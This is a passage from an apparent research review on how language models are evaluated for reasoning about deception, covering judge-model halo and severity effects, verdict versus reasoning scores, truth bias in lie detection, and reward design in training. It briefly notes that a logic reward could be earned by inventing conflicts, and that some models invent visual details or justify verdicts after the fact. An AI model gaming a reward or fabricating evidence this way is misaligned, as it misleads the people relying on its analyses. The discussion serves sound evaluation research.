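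In one example, a summary reports Brian's advice that other brands of tablet are better than Apple. The damaged version has Brian recommend Apple and warn against Samsung. It is false, but the sentences are as fluent as before. These are the average falls in GPT-3.5's scores for four kinds of damage:

| Damage | Criterion that should fall | Fall in that criterion | Fall in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
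| A fact that contradicts the source | Non-contradiction | 3.68 | 2.80 |
| An invented addition | Non-hallucination | 2.17 | 0.27 |
| A deleted sentence | Informativeness | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | Coherence | 0.15 | 0.17 |

A contradiction lowered the scores on every criterion, including grammar. An invented addition lowered the scores on unrelated criteria far less, so how much the criteria are confused with each other depends on the type of error. Deleting a sentence or scrambling the order barely changed the scores, even on the criterion meant to measure that error.

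If a judge of deception reasoning behaved like this, one false claim, such as that Zhang hit Feng with a skate, would lower all four scores. Leaving out a piece of evidence might not lower even the completeness score, although the reference answer should help the judge notice the omission.

Telling the models to consider only the criterion being scored helped only slightly and inconsistently. More detailed definitions made GPT-3.5's scores for different criteria somewhat less alike, but it still confused the criteria. GPT-4 detected more of the damage than GPT-3.5 but also changed unrelated scores more.

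These models are now obsolete, so the study can't show how current judges behave. It is still relevant to the 2024 benchmark, where GPT-4 was the judge. Hu and colleagues also found in a preliminary test that GPT-3.5's scores on one criterion could correlate better with human scores on a different criterion than on the same one. The comparison of GPT-4 with the annotators above showed the same pattern.

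### Five criteria that moved together

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues looked for the same problem in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions, in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025). Four judge models compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The judges had instructions not to mix the criteria and to ignore completeness when judging correctness. The rank correlation was still above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria.

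The judges compared answers from models ranging from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A very weak model gives answers that are wrong, incomplete and badly written, so general ability may account for part of the correlation here too.

The overall verdicts make a simple halo effect less likely. If each judge based every score on a single impression, its scores on the five criteria should predict its verdict almost perfectly. They accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's verdicts, but only 10% to 13% of the variation in DeepSeek-R1-32B's when it did not reason first. Those DeepSeek-R1-32B verdicts must have depended mostly on something other than the five scores, or on chance.

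Feuer and colleagues also had judges score correctness, conciseness and style separately. The scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. Feuer and colleagues conclude that grading everything at once did not cause the failures. The stable ranking is weak support for this, because models that differ a lot in ability would rank in much the same order under almost any sensible scoring procedure.

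### Severity and halo in essay grading

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) treats judge models the way examination boards treat human examiners. Twelve models from four providers graded essays from a set of 2,377. The set contains 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's university entrance exam, and the rest are English school essays. The Brazilian essays get up to 200 points for each of five competencies.

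The largest effect was severity, a grader's tendency to score high or low whatever the quality of the work. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the Brazilian essays 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it, a gap of 219 on a scale of 1,000. Both models' scores correlated with the human scores at about 0.5. Correlation doesn't measure severity, because it stays the same if a grader takes 200 points off every essay.

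In the 2024 results, GPT-4 scored on average about half a point lower than the annotators on factual accuracy, completeness and depth, and half a point higher on logic. So GPT-4 gave all eleven models their highest score on logic, while the annotators gave seven of them their highest score on factual accuracy. A conclusion from GPT-4's scores that language models argue better than they check facts would reflect how GPT-4 scores as much as how the models perform.

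Sunkavalli measured halo with a statistical model that estimates the quality of each essay, the severity of each judge and the difficulty of each competency. The model predicts each score from these estimates, and the residual is the difference between the actual and predicted scores. If a judge's residuals for different competencies still correlate, the judge's overall impression of the essay may be affecting those scores. Correlations between the judges' raw sub-scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, but Sunkavalli says this is not evidence of halo on its own, because good writers tend to do well on everything. The residual correlations averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

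Whether this is worse than human halo is unclear. The planned comparison used trained raters of English essays, whose residual correlations averaged 0.15, so the judges appeared to have more halo than people. But the judges had graded Brazilian essays with a different rubric. When they graded the same English essays on the same traits as the raters, the result reversed:

| Essay set | Judges' median | Judges' range | The two human raters |
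|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human raters' residual correlations were between 0.00 and 0.26 when analysed without the judges and between 0.36 and 0.59 when analysed with them, even though the raters' scores were the same. The measure evidently depends on whose scores are analysed together. Sunkavalli added the second comparison only after seeing the result of the first, and regards the question as unresolved.

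Grading each competency in a separate call may reduce the halo effect. When six of the cheaper judges regraded 125 essays this way, the median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with a drop for five of the six. This part of the study was exploratory, but it compared the same judges on the same essays, so neither general ability nor the choice of essays explains the change. The remaining correlation suggests that some halo can survive separate prompts, which the 2024 benchmark already used.

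### Ten dimensions for German law

Nagl and colleagues divide their rubric for German legal exams into ten dimensions. Seven cover the steps of legal reasoning, and the other three cover organisation, terminology and formalities. The seven reasoning dimensions alone rank the 12 systems in the same order as all ten do, on both sets of exam questions.

The seven carry 90 of the 100 points, so the other three were unlikely to change the order. This result therefore does not prove that the extra dimensions are redundant.

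The scores behind the ranking are more informative. On the smaller set of exams, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 67.6% of the points for legal reasoning and Llama 4 earned 33.4%. Subtracting these points from the total scores shows that Opus earned about 85% of the points for form and Llama about 77%. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, therefore scored Llama about half as high as Opus on reasoning but nearly as high on form. A strong halo effect would have lowered Llama's form score along with its reasoning score.

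This is good evidence that a recent judge model can separate reasoning from presentation. It doesn't show that the model can separate one aspect of reasoning from another, which is harder and is what scoring reasoning about deception requires. There is also some reason for caution about model-written texts, because the judge's agreement with human graders on whether the result was correct fell from 0.76 for solutions by people to 0.62 for solutions by language models. Agreement fell at least as much on several other dimensions, including problem depth.

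### A test for analyses of lies

The method that Hu and colleagues used would work for deception reasoning. A researcher would start with good analyses of the 191 interrogations and make four small edits to each, one per dimension. For an analysis of Zhang's answer, the edits might be:

| Edit | Score that should fall |
|---|---|
| Say that Zhang and Xie used roller skates, when it was Zhang and Wang | Factual accuracy |
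| Cut the sentence about the injuries | Completeness |
| Keep every fact, but argue that "someone" must mean Zhang because he later stabbed an officer | Logic |
| Replace the reason he chose "someone" over a flat denial with a fact already mentioned | Depth |

A fifth edit would reword the analysis without changing its meaning, so no score should fall. Where possible, the edits should keep the length about the same, since some judges give longer analyses higher scores. Legal experts or other careful readers would first have to confirm that each of the other four edits worsens the analysis only on the dimension it targets. If a language model did this check, the study would be comparing one model's judgment of logic with another's.

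Each edited text is compared with its own original, so differences in ability between models can't affect the result. A simple summary is the share of the total drop in scores that falls on the dimension the edit targets. If the false claim about Xie lowers factual accuracy by 2 points and no other score, the share is 1.00. If it lowers all four scores by half a point, the share is 0.25, which is what a judge with a single overall impression would produce.

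The test also has to check that the right score falls, because a judge that never changes its scores would leave the unrelated dimensions unchanged too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that judges often fail this part of the test. Seven judge models assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. At a comparable setting for all seven, edits that human annotators had decided should not matter left the verdict unchanged 94.5% of the time, but edits they had decided should matter changed it only 31.9% of the time.

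The judges were better at noticing when a claim was broadened, such as from "this basin" to "all basins", than when it was made more confident. This matters especially in analyses of lies, where "he may have been protecting Wang" and "he was protecting Wang" need very different evidence. The logic edits should therefore include some that only remove a "may" or a "probably".

To find out why the scores move together, the researcher could run four versions of the test, using either the 2024 rubrics or rubrics without overlapping phrases, and scoring all four dimensions either in one call or in separate calls. If removing the overlapping phrases stops the unrelated scores from falling, the rubrics were the cause. If separate calls stop it, the cause was a halo effect. If neither does, the judge probably doesn't distinguish the dimensions, just as GPT-3.5 did not distinguish contradiction from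 bad grammar.

Human graders need a different arrangement, because someone who has read the original will recognise the edited version. With eight annotators, two could grade each dimension without seeing the other rubrics. One person's overall impression could then no longer make the four scores more alike, although a polished analysis might still impress every grader.

The computing for this would cost little. Grading six versions of 191 analyses in all four ways would take 11,460 calls to a judge model, about a tenth of the number in Sunkavalli's study, which cost roughly $460. Most of the expense would be paying people to check the edits.

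## What a right-or-wrong verdict shows and what it misses

A grader marks a verdict just by comparing one word with a label, so there is no rubric to misread and no halo effect. But the mark doesn't show how well the model reasoned about the lie, because good and bad reasoning can both lead to a right or wrong verdict.

### The four cases

Suppose Zhang later admits that he was trying to mislead the officer about the roller skates, so "lie" is the correct label. A model that assessed his answer earlier could have been in any of four positions:

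| | Good reasons | Bad reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Right verdict ("lie")** | He used the skates himself, so "someone" and "might have" conceal what he knew | He later stabbed a police officer, so nothing he says is true |
| **Wrong verdict ("not a lie")** | The officer asked only about tools, and he named the right one | He says "I remember", and liars never claim to remember anything |

Under verdict accuracy, the argument about the stabbing gets full credit and the argument about the officer's question gets none. Graded scores would roughly reverse this, because good reasons earn credit whatever the verdict.

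A wrong verdict reached through good reasoning isn't always a failure. The analyst in the earlier example, who put the probability of a lie at 65%, should answer "lie" if forced to choose, and will be wrong in about 35% of such cases even if the reasoning is sound. A right verdict reached through bad reasoning is more worrying because the same reasoning will fail in other cases. For example, the argument about the stabbing would also imply that Zhang is lying when he gives his own name.

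*Hidden in Plain Sight* contains examples from courtroom transcripts. In one, a truthful witness says "I ask hm I asked about the battery". A model correctly labeled this testimony truthful, partly on the grounds that it showed no hesitation. In another, a witness says "um" twice while lying, and a model labeled that testimony truthful too, again citing a lack of hesitation. The reason is false both times, but verdict accuracy counts the first answer as correct.

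The choice of dataset can also make a reason seem better than it is. Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, often cited vagueness as a sign of lying. It called 14 courtroom statements deceptive for being vague and was right about 11. It did the same with 16 statements in which people described someone they liked or disliked, and was right about only 5.

Outside lie detection, *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot falsified definitions. GPT-5.2 spotted 96.1% of them with its reasoning mode on and 96.2% with it off. But its explanations were almost always correct with reasoning on and contained some mistakes with it off. Verdict accuracy alone does not show this difference. According to the study, every model would score lower if an answer counted only when its explanation was also correct.

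### What a label adds

Unlike graded scores, verdict accuracy can be measured against a label that the grader didn't produce. A judge model may give confident accusations higher scores for logic and depth, but a false accusation still counts as wrong against the label.

Some labels are more reliable than others. Researchers who pay people to invent hotel reviews know which reviews are invented. The courtroom dataset in *Hidden in Plain Sight* takes its labels from trial outcomes and treats a guilty verdict as a sign of deception, so an honest defendant who is wrongly convicted counts as a liar. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to label recordings of Werewolf games, based on the rules and a record of each player's role and secret actions. People checked a fifth of the labels in one set and agreed with 96.6% of those they checked.

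An external record can also help score reasons. *QUACK* (2026), a test of AI agents in a game of deduction, checks each claim an agent makes against the game's log instead of using a judge model. The case file in deception reasoning could be used in the same way to check factual accuracy, though not to check claims about what Zhang intended.

A good set of labels also includes truthful statements, which the 2024 task lacks. Chen and colleagues show each model a potential lie and ask why it may be one. A model that would accuse anyone can do well under all four rubrics if it takes its facts from the file, matches the points in the reference answer, arranges them in a sensible order and adds a motive. The test would not reveal that the model could write an equally polished accusation against an honest suspect.

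The same gap makes some verdict scores hard to interpret. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) tested whether models could recognise misrepresentations of scientific studies. With the full study as evidence, GPT-5 labelled 32.5% of the claims incorrect when given a basic prompt and 74.6% when given detailed fact-checking instructions. Every claim in the set was false, so the figure would also have risen if the detailed instructions had just made GPT-5 more likely to label any claim incorrect. The test would need to include true claims to show whether that happened.

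*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) shows how misleading right-or-wrong scoring can be. Markowitz and Levine had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, play various characters and judge whether people were lying. The 12 experiments used more than 19,000 of these simulated participants (Michigan State University, 2025). They found that the model recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. Such a model would appear excellent on a test containing only lies, but its accuracy on a test with equal numbers of lies and truths would be (85.8 + 19.5) ÷ 2, or about 53%, barely better than guessing.

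Chen and colleagues' dataset could be extended to include truthful statements. For each case, GPT-4 could write a second interrogation from an altered file. In the second version of the roller-skate case, only Wang would use skates, and Zhang would watch from too far away to be sure what he saw. "I remember someone might have used roller skates" would then be an honest answer. The model would have to say whether the sentence is a lie and why, with no suggestion in the prompt that it may be one. A model that accused Zhang in both versions would get one verdict right and one wrong, however well it wrote. At the original cost of under $2 each, 191 new dialogues would cost less than $400, and someone would need to check them.

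### The same accuracy with different biases

Even when a test includes truthful statements, a single accuracy figure doesn't show what kind of mistakes a model makes. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) had each of eight language models judge the same 200 hotel reviews, half genuine and half invented, under three differently worded prompts, for a total of 4,800 verdicts. They also measured truth bias, the share of reviews a model called truthful. A model with no bias should call about half of these reviews truthful.

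The numbers of genuine and invented reviews that a model judged correctly follow from its accuracy and its truth bias. Here are two pairs of models with similar accuracy:

| Model | Prompt | Verdict accuracy | Called truthful | Genuine reviews right, of 100 | Invented reviews right, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Neutral | 54.5% | 94.5% | 99 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Neutral | 54.0% | 60.0% | 64 | 44 |
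| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mentions deception | 59.5% | 29.0% | About 39 | About 80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Mentions deception | 58.5% | 65.5% | 74 | 43 |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 are half a point apart in accuracy, but GPT-4.1 labelled nearly everything truthful, while V3 had only a mild bias in that direction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku are one point apart, yet Sonnet labelled most reviews as lies and Haiku labelled most of them truthful. A website that used GPT-4.1 to remove fake reviews would miss 90% of them. If it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the second prompt, it would delete about 60% of the genuine ones.

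The wording of the prompt had a large effect on some models. When a neutral prompt asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 66.5% of the reviews truthful. When the prompt began by saying the text might be deceptive or truthful, the figure fell to 29%, and accuracy fell from 69.5% to 59.5%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, from 94.5% to 93%. The question in the 2024 task is more leading than either of these prompts.

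Giving models background material can also shift the bias. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) gave models material on different theories of deception. Truth-default theory, which holds that people assume honesty unless something makes them suspicious, generally led the models to call more messages truthful. The verifiability approach, which looks for checkable details, made them more inclined to call messages lies in four of five datasets.

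Barkett and colleagues paired three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same companies. The reasoning models had a lower average truth bias, 59.3% compared with 71.0%, and the researchers suggest that reasoning interrupts a tendency to accept what people write as true. But DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, had a higher truth bias than its ordinary model, V3, under all three prompts, so the lower average comes from the OpenAI and Anthropic pairs. Another reasoning model, o4-mini, identified only 7 of the 100 invented reviews under the neutral prompt.

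Barkett and colleagues interpret the high truth bias of models such as GPT-4.1 as a form of sycophancy. That seems doubtful, because the prompts don't say what the user thinks of the reviews, and a model that answered "truthful" by default would produce the same numbers. The study recorded only verdicts, which fit both explanations. Grading the models' reasons as well might have helped to separate them. A model that fails to detect signs that a review is invented would need a different remedy from one that detects them and still answers "truthful".

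### MISID: verdicts and reasons from the same models

MISID, a benchmark of social strategy games that Lin and colleagues published in April 2026, contains 3,962 utterances by 15 players, taken from 9.15 hours of online video. Of these utterances, 2,191 are labeled as truthful and 1,771 as lies. Games can run to 555 turns, so the evidence against a statement may come from much earlier in the game.

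Models receive a lie-detection score, which is plain verdict accuracy, and a lie-reasoning score from a judge model. A further score covers hidden intent, meaning what the player was really trying to achieve. These are the results for the models that received only text, with descriptions of the players' behaviour in place of the video:

| Model | Verdict accuracy | Lie reasoning | Hidden intent |
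|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4-Fast | 61.5 | 50.7 | 40.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.7 | 52.4 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.9 | 53.2 | 36.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.3 | 49.5 | 44.2 |
| GPT-4o | 49.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 43.9 | 36.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 34.6 | 38.3 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 34.6 | 32.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 34.6 | 29.0 | 22.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 23.1 | 27.3 | 21.7 |

Grok-4-Fast scores highest on verdicts, GPT-5.1 on explaining lies and DeepSeek-V3 on inferring hidden intent. GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3-Max have identical verdict accuracy, but their lie-reasoning scores range from 29.0 to 38.3. Still, verdict accuracy and lie-reasoning scores have a correlation of 0.94 across the ten models, so either is enough to separate the stronger models from the weaker ones.

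The verdict scores are also low. If the test had the same mix of truths and lies as the whole dataset, a program that always answered "truth" would score 55.3%. Only Grok-4-Fast and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher.

The text models averaged 44.25 for verdicts and 42.51 for lie reasoning. Lin and colleagues take the gap as a sign that models often have flawed reasons even when they guess the right label. These averages can't show that, though it may well be true.

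One problem is that the two numbers are on different scales. The 44.25 is a percentage of correct answers, while the 42.51 is an average mark from a judge model. A more generous judge could push the reasoning average above the verdict average without any change in the explanations. Reasoning scores also don't always trail verdict scores, although Lin and colleagues write that they do. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1 scored higher for reasoning than for verdicts, as did Gemini 3 Flash among the models that watched the video.

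The averages also combine explanations for right and wrong verdicts. Suppose explanations for right verdicts averaged 90 points and those for wrong verdicts averaged 5. The overall average would be 0.4425 × 90 + 0.5575 × 5, or about 42.6, and right verdicts would nearly always come with strong reasoning. If the two groups averaged 20 and 60 instead, the overall average would be about 42.3, but right verdicts would mostly come with poor reasoning. To support their conclusion, Lin and colleagues would need to report the average reasoning score for right verdicts alone.

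The test set may have been very small, although Lin and colleagues don't give its size. Eight of the ten verdict scores in the table are multiples of 1/26, after rounding. For example, 61.54% is 16 out of 26, and 53.85% is 14 out of 26. If there were 26 test statements, Grok-4-Fast beat GPT-5.1 by only two statements, and a model that guessed at random could easily score 10 points above or below 50%. The scores of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o aren't multiples of 1/26, so 26 is a guess. Still, the possibility of such a small test set is a good reason not to rely on the order of the top three models.

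Video may have made GPT-4o's reasoning about lies worse, which its verdicts alone would not show. The model scored about 50% on verdicts whether it received the video or only text, but its lie-reasoning score was 45.8 with video and 48.3 without. Lin and colleagues found that models with video often ignored what they saw and invented visual details to fit the speaker's words. An invented detail, such as a frown, makes the explanation worse even if the verdict stays the same.

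Lin and colleagues also tested a method that turns sound and video into separate factual descriptions, finds relevant facts from earlier in the game and links them in a chain of evidence before the model answers. With this method, GPT-5.1 gained about 6 points for both verdicts and lie reasoning, and 16 for hidden intent. Part of the hidden-intent gain may come from the better verdicts, because the benchmark caps the hidden-intent score when the verdict is wrong. Grok-4-Fast lost 5.6 points for lie reasoning but only 1.7 for verdicts, so its verdict score alone would understate how much the method hurt its performance.

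### Training on verdicts and training on reasons

If a model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, training it to get verdicts right might teach it to make up its reasons. Song and colleagues built ThinkDeception, published in June 2026, partly to prevent this. They first compared four general-purpose models on video clips from four datasets, scoring each model's reasoning from 1 to 5.

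| Model | Verdict accuracy | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6v | 53.3% | 2.05 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 49.2% | 2.57 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 49.0% | 2.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.2% | 2.19 |

GLM-4.6v scored highest on verdicts and lowest on reasoning. All four models' verdicts were close to guessing, so its lead may have little to do with understanding the clips. The reasoning scores may also favour the two Qwen models, because Song and colleagues used Qwen3-Omni-30B to write the dataset's worked examples of good reasoning.

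Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on those worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They compared several sets of rewards.

| Training | Verdict accuracy | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 58.0% | 2.85 |
| Plus rewards for the right verdict and format | 67.4% | 3.27 |
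| Full method | 73.8% | 3.65 |
| Full method without the reward for describing faces and voices accurately | 69.3% | 3.15 |
| Full method without the logic reward | 70.9% | 3.22 |

Rewarding only the verdict and the format raised the reasoning score from 2.85 to 3.27, about half of the total improvement. These rewards did not ruin the reasoning as feared, at least here. The score probably rose because the model writes its reasons before its answer, so training that strengthens correct answers also strengthens the reasoning that led to them. The format reward may also have helped by requiring every step of the analysis.

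The two versions in the last two rows had some reward for reasoning and gave better verdicts than the version with none, but, more surprisingly, their reasoning scores were slightly lower. The differences are at most 0.12 on a five-point scale and could be due to chance. Still, they don't support the idea that any reward for reasoning is better than none, or that better verdicts always come with better reasons.

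The logic reward partly rewards the model for reaching the right verdict. The model gains a point for discussing a conflict between the speaker's words, face and voice if the clip is deceptive, and loses a point for discussing one if the clip is truthful. The rule doesn't check whether the conflict exists, so a model could earn the reward by inventing one whenever it suspected a lie. A grader of factual accuracy would penalise that invention.

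DeceptionX, the system built by Zhang and colleagues, rewards a model for citing the right evidence as well as for reaching the right verdict. A correct verdict earns 1.5 points and a wrong one loses 1. The evidence reward uses the similarity measure described earlier and is worth up to about 1 point, but the model loses a point if the similarity is too low. A model that guesses the right verdict and invents its evidence is therefore less likely to earn a high reward.

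Zhang and colleagues also report an evidence score when they compare DeceptionX with other language models, and models with similar accuracy can differ widely on it. On Bag-of-Lies, a set of laboratory recordings, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen2.5-Omni had accuracies of 43.7% and 44.4% but evidence scores of 23.5 and 51.6. Much of the gap in evidence scores probably exists because Qwen2.5-VL received only the video and couldn't cite anything about the speaker's voice.

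Zhang and colleagues use only verdict scores for the remaining comparisons. This makes sense for older lie detectors that give no reasons, but less sense for tests that remove parts of their own system to see what each contributes. Removing the three-stage training lowered accuracy, but without evidence scores nobody can tell whether it also made the evidence worse. They also don't test the system with only the evidence reward removed, so its contribution is unknown.

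One of those verdict scores, F1, can be generous to a model that accuses everyone. F1 combines the share of lies that a model catches with the share of its accusations that are correct, and it gives no credit for recognising an honest speaker. Suppose a program always answers "lie". These would be its scores, given the mix of lies and truths in each dataset, next to DeceptionX's:

| Dataset | Always "lie": accuracy | Always "lie": F1 | DeceptionX: accuracy | DeceptionX: F1 |
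|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOLOS (game show) | 53.7 | 69.9 | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| Bag-of-Lies (laboratory) | 49.8 | 66.5 | 61.4 | 63.9 |
| MU3D (laboratory) | 50.0 | 66.7 | 60.6 | 61.8 |

DeceptionX has clearly higher accuracy than always answering "lie" would, but its F1 is lower on two of the three datasets. This assumes that Zhang and colleagues calculated F1 for lies alone and that their test clips had the same mix of truths and lies as the full datasets. A constant answer can also score well on accuracy when a dataset is lopsided. In Box of Lies, another game-show dataset, 862 of 1,049 clips are deceptive, so always answering "lie" would be right 82% of the time. Song and colleagues' best model scored 69.4% on clips from that show, but that score is hard to judge without knowing the mix of truths and lies in their test.

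### Whether the reasons produce the verdict

A good analysis next to a right verdict suggests that the analysis led the model to the verdict. But language models write from beginning to end, so reasons that come after the verdict can't have produced it. Those reasons may still describe what influenced the model, or the model may have made them up to justify the verdict.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah and colleagues tested both orders with two small models. These are the verdict accuracies:

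| Model | Statements | Verdict first | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Courtroom testimony | 65.7% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Descriptions of people | 56.5% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hotel reviews | 61.4% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Courtroom testimony | 68.2% | 58.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Descriptions of people | 53.9% | 50.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Hotel reviews | 59.7% | 61.6% |

Giving the verdict first worked better in five of the six comparisons. Reasoning first apparently did affect these models' verdicts, but usually for the worse. Miah and colleagues think models struggle to reason about cues to deception because the cues are so ambiguous.

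Accuracy sometimes changed when models were asked to justify their verdicts after giving them. GPT-4o's accuracy on hotel reviews fell from 68.4% with a verdict alone to 64.2% with a justification afterwards, while Llama 3.1's accuracy on descriptions of people rose from 51.7% to 56.5%. The justifications can't have caused these changes, since the models hadn't written them yet. The instruction to justify the verdict may have had an effect, or the differences may be chance.

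These results don't show that reasoning first is always a mistake, because Miah and colleagues compared the two orders in only two models, both now old and small even at the time. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer. One of them, OpenAI's o3, judged 67% of the reviews correctly under the neutral prompt in Barkett and colleagues' study, compared with 54.5% for GPT-4.1. However, those two models differ in more than reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, did no better than V3 under the same prompt.

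For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model reached its verdict through the reasons it gives. If its analysis includes the fact that Zhang used the skates himself, an officer can check this against the file and use it in the next interview, even if the model decided Zhang was lying before it looked for evidence. Human judges sometimes reach a decision before they write their reasons, and lawyers can still assess the written argument. The four graded scores likewise measure the quality of an analysis as an argument.

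It matters more to somebody who has to rely on the model's next verdict. The altered file described earlier would test whether the model's stated reasons produce its verdicts. A model that calls Zhang a liar because he used the skates should change its verdict, or at least become less sure, when the file shows that only Wang used them. If it still answers "lie" and finds a new reason, its stated reasons probably don't produce its verdicts. The 2024 task can't be used for this test in its original form because the prompt assumes a potential lie, so the model has to find something wrong with the sentence whatever the file contains.

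## Assigning the scores and combining them

Anyone who grades an analysis has to decide how to present the rubrics to the judge, how many judges to use and what to do with the four scores. Each decision can change which analysis ranks highest.

### One dimension at a time or all four together

Chen and colleagues wrote a separate grading prompt for each dimension. Showing the judge all four rubrics and asking for four scores at once would take less compute. Sunkavalli's small experiment with essays suggests that this would increase the halo effect but might not make the scores less accurate.

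*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested accuracy directly. Three inexpensive judge models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek each used both methods to grade nine sets of essays, dialogues and other answers that people had already graded, giving 27 comparisons. The two methods were equally accurate to within five percentage points in 16 comparisons, and the result was unclear in seven.

Of the four clear differences, two were gains and two were losses. Reading the whole rubric at once raised the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash by about 6 points each on essays by English learners. It lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on long answers to questions and Gemini's by 4.5 points on chatbot replies. Luna's gain on the essays was uneven. Its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% for syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% for cohesion.

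Individual verdicts changed more than these averages suggest. Luna gave a different verdict on 24.3% of the items when it read the whole rubric. But on a sample of the material, repeating an identical request changed 13.8% of its verdicts, so more than half of the difference is probably random variation.

Grading one criterion at a time took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini, mostly because a judge writes an explanation for every criterion either way. That seems a reasonable price for scoring deception reasoning. The study did not test whether one method is more likely to make mistakes on all four dimensions of the same analysis, a difference that average accuracy can hide.

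A judge can instead be asked for a single overall score, which *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) models as a weighted average of the criteria. Suppose one analysis of Zhang's answer is 4 points better than another for factual accuracy but 2 points worse on each of the other three dimensions. With equal weights, accuracy adds 1 point to the first analysis's relative score and the other dimensions subtract 1.5. The judge therefore prefers the second analysis, and the overall scores don't show that it is less accurate.

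### More judges, few extra opinions

A grader who doesn't trust one judge model might use several and take a vote. This works well if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the mistakes differed among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each pair was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

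Kohli converts the number of judges into a number of independent votes:

Effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if their errors are unrelated (r = 0), and as one vote if they always err together (r = 1). The measured correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as fewer than 2.6 votes.

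The majority was right 72.0% of the time. In a simulation, independent judges with the same individual error rates reached about 94%. All nine real judges were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas the expected number for independent judges was less than one. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

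The best single judge scored 71.8% on this set and clearly beat the panel on two others. Panels are still useful, because a researcher needs human labels to find out which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% individually, so the panel did better than a judge picked at random would on average.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, taking the median score of several judges never reliably beat using the most accurate judge alone. If three judge models all accept the "witness testimony" in the printed analysis of Zhang's answer, their agreement is weak evidence that the file mentions a witness. Splitting the analysis into claims and searching the file for each one would be a better check than adding a fourth judge.

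### Judges that grade half of the rubric

A judge can also follow only part of its instructions. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three qualified examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. The official rules combine the correctness of the conclusion and the quality of the reasoning in one score out of 10. A correct conclusion earns 7 or 8 points with good reasoning but at most 1 with unusable reasoning, which is less than the 2 to 4 points for a wrong conclusion with good reasoning.

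In three of the answers, the candidate reached the correct conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case. The rules don't specify whether reasoning with this gap is good or unusable.

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

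GPT-5.4 Mini effectively graded only the conclusion. It wrote that the reasoning was wrong or incomplete but still placed the answers in the category for good reasoning. GPT-5.4 Nano focused on the reasoning and gave two of the answers almost no credit despite their correct conclusions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, as if marking them pass or fail.

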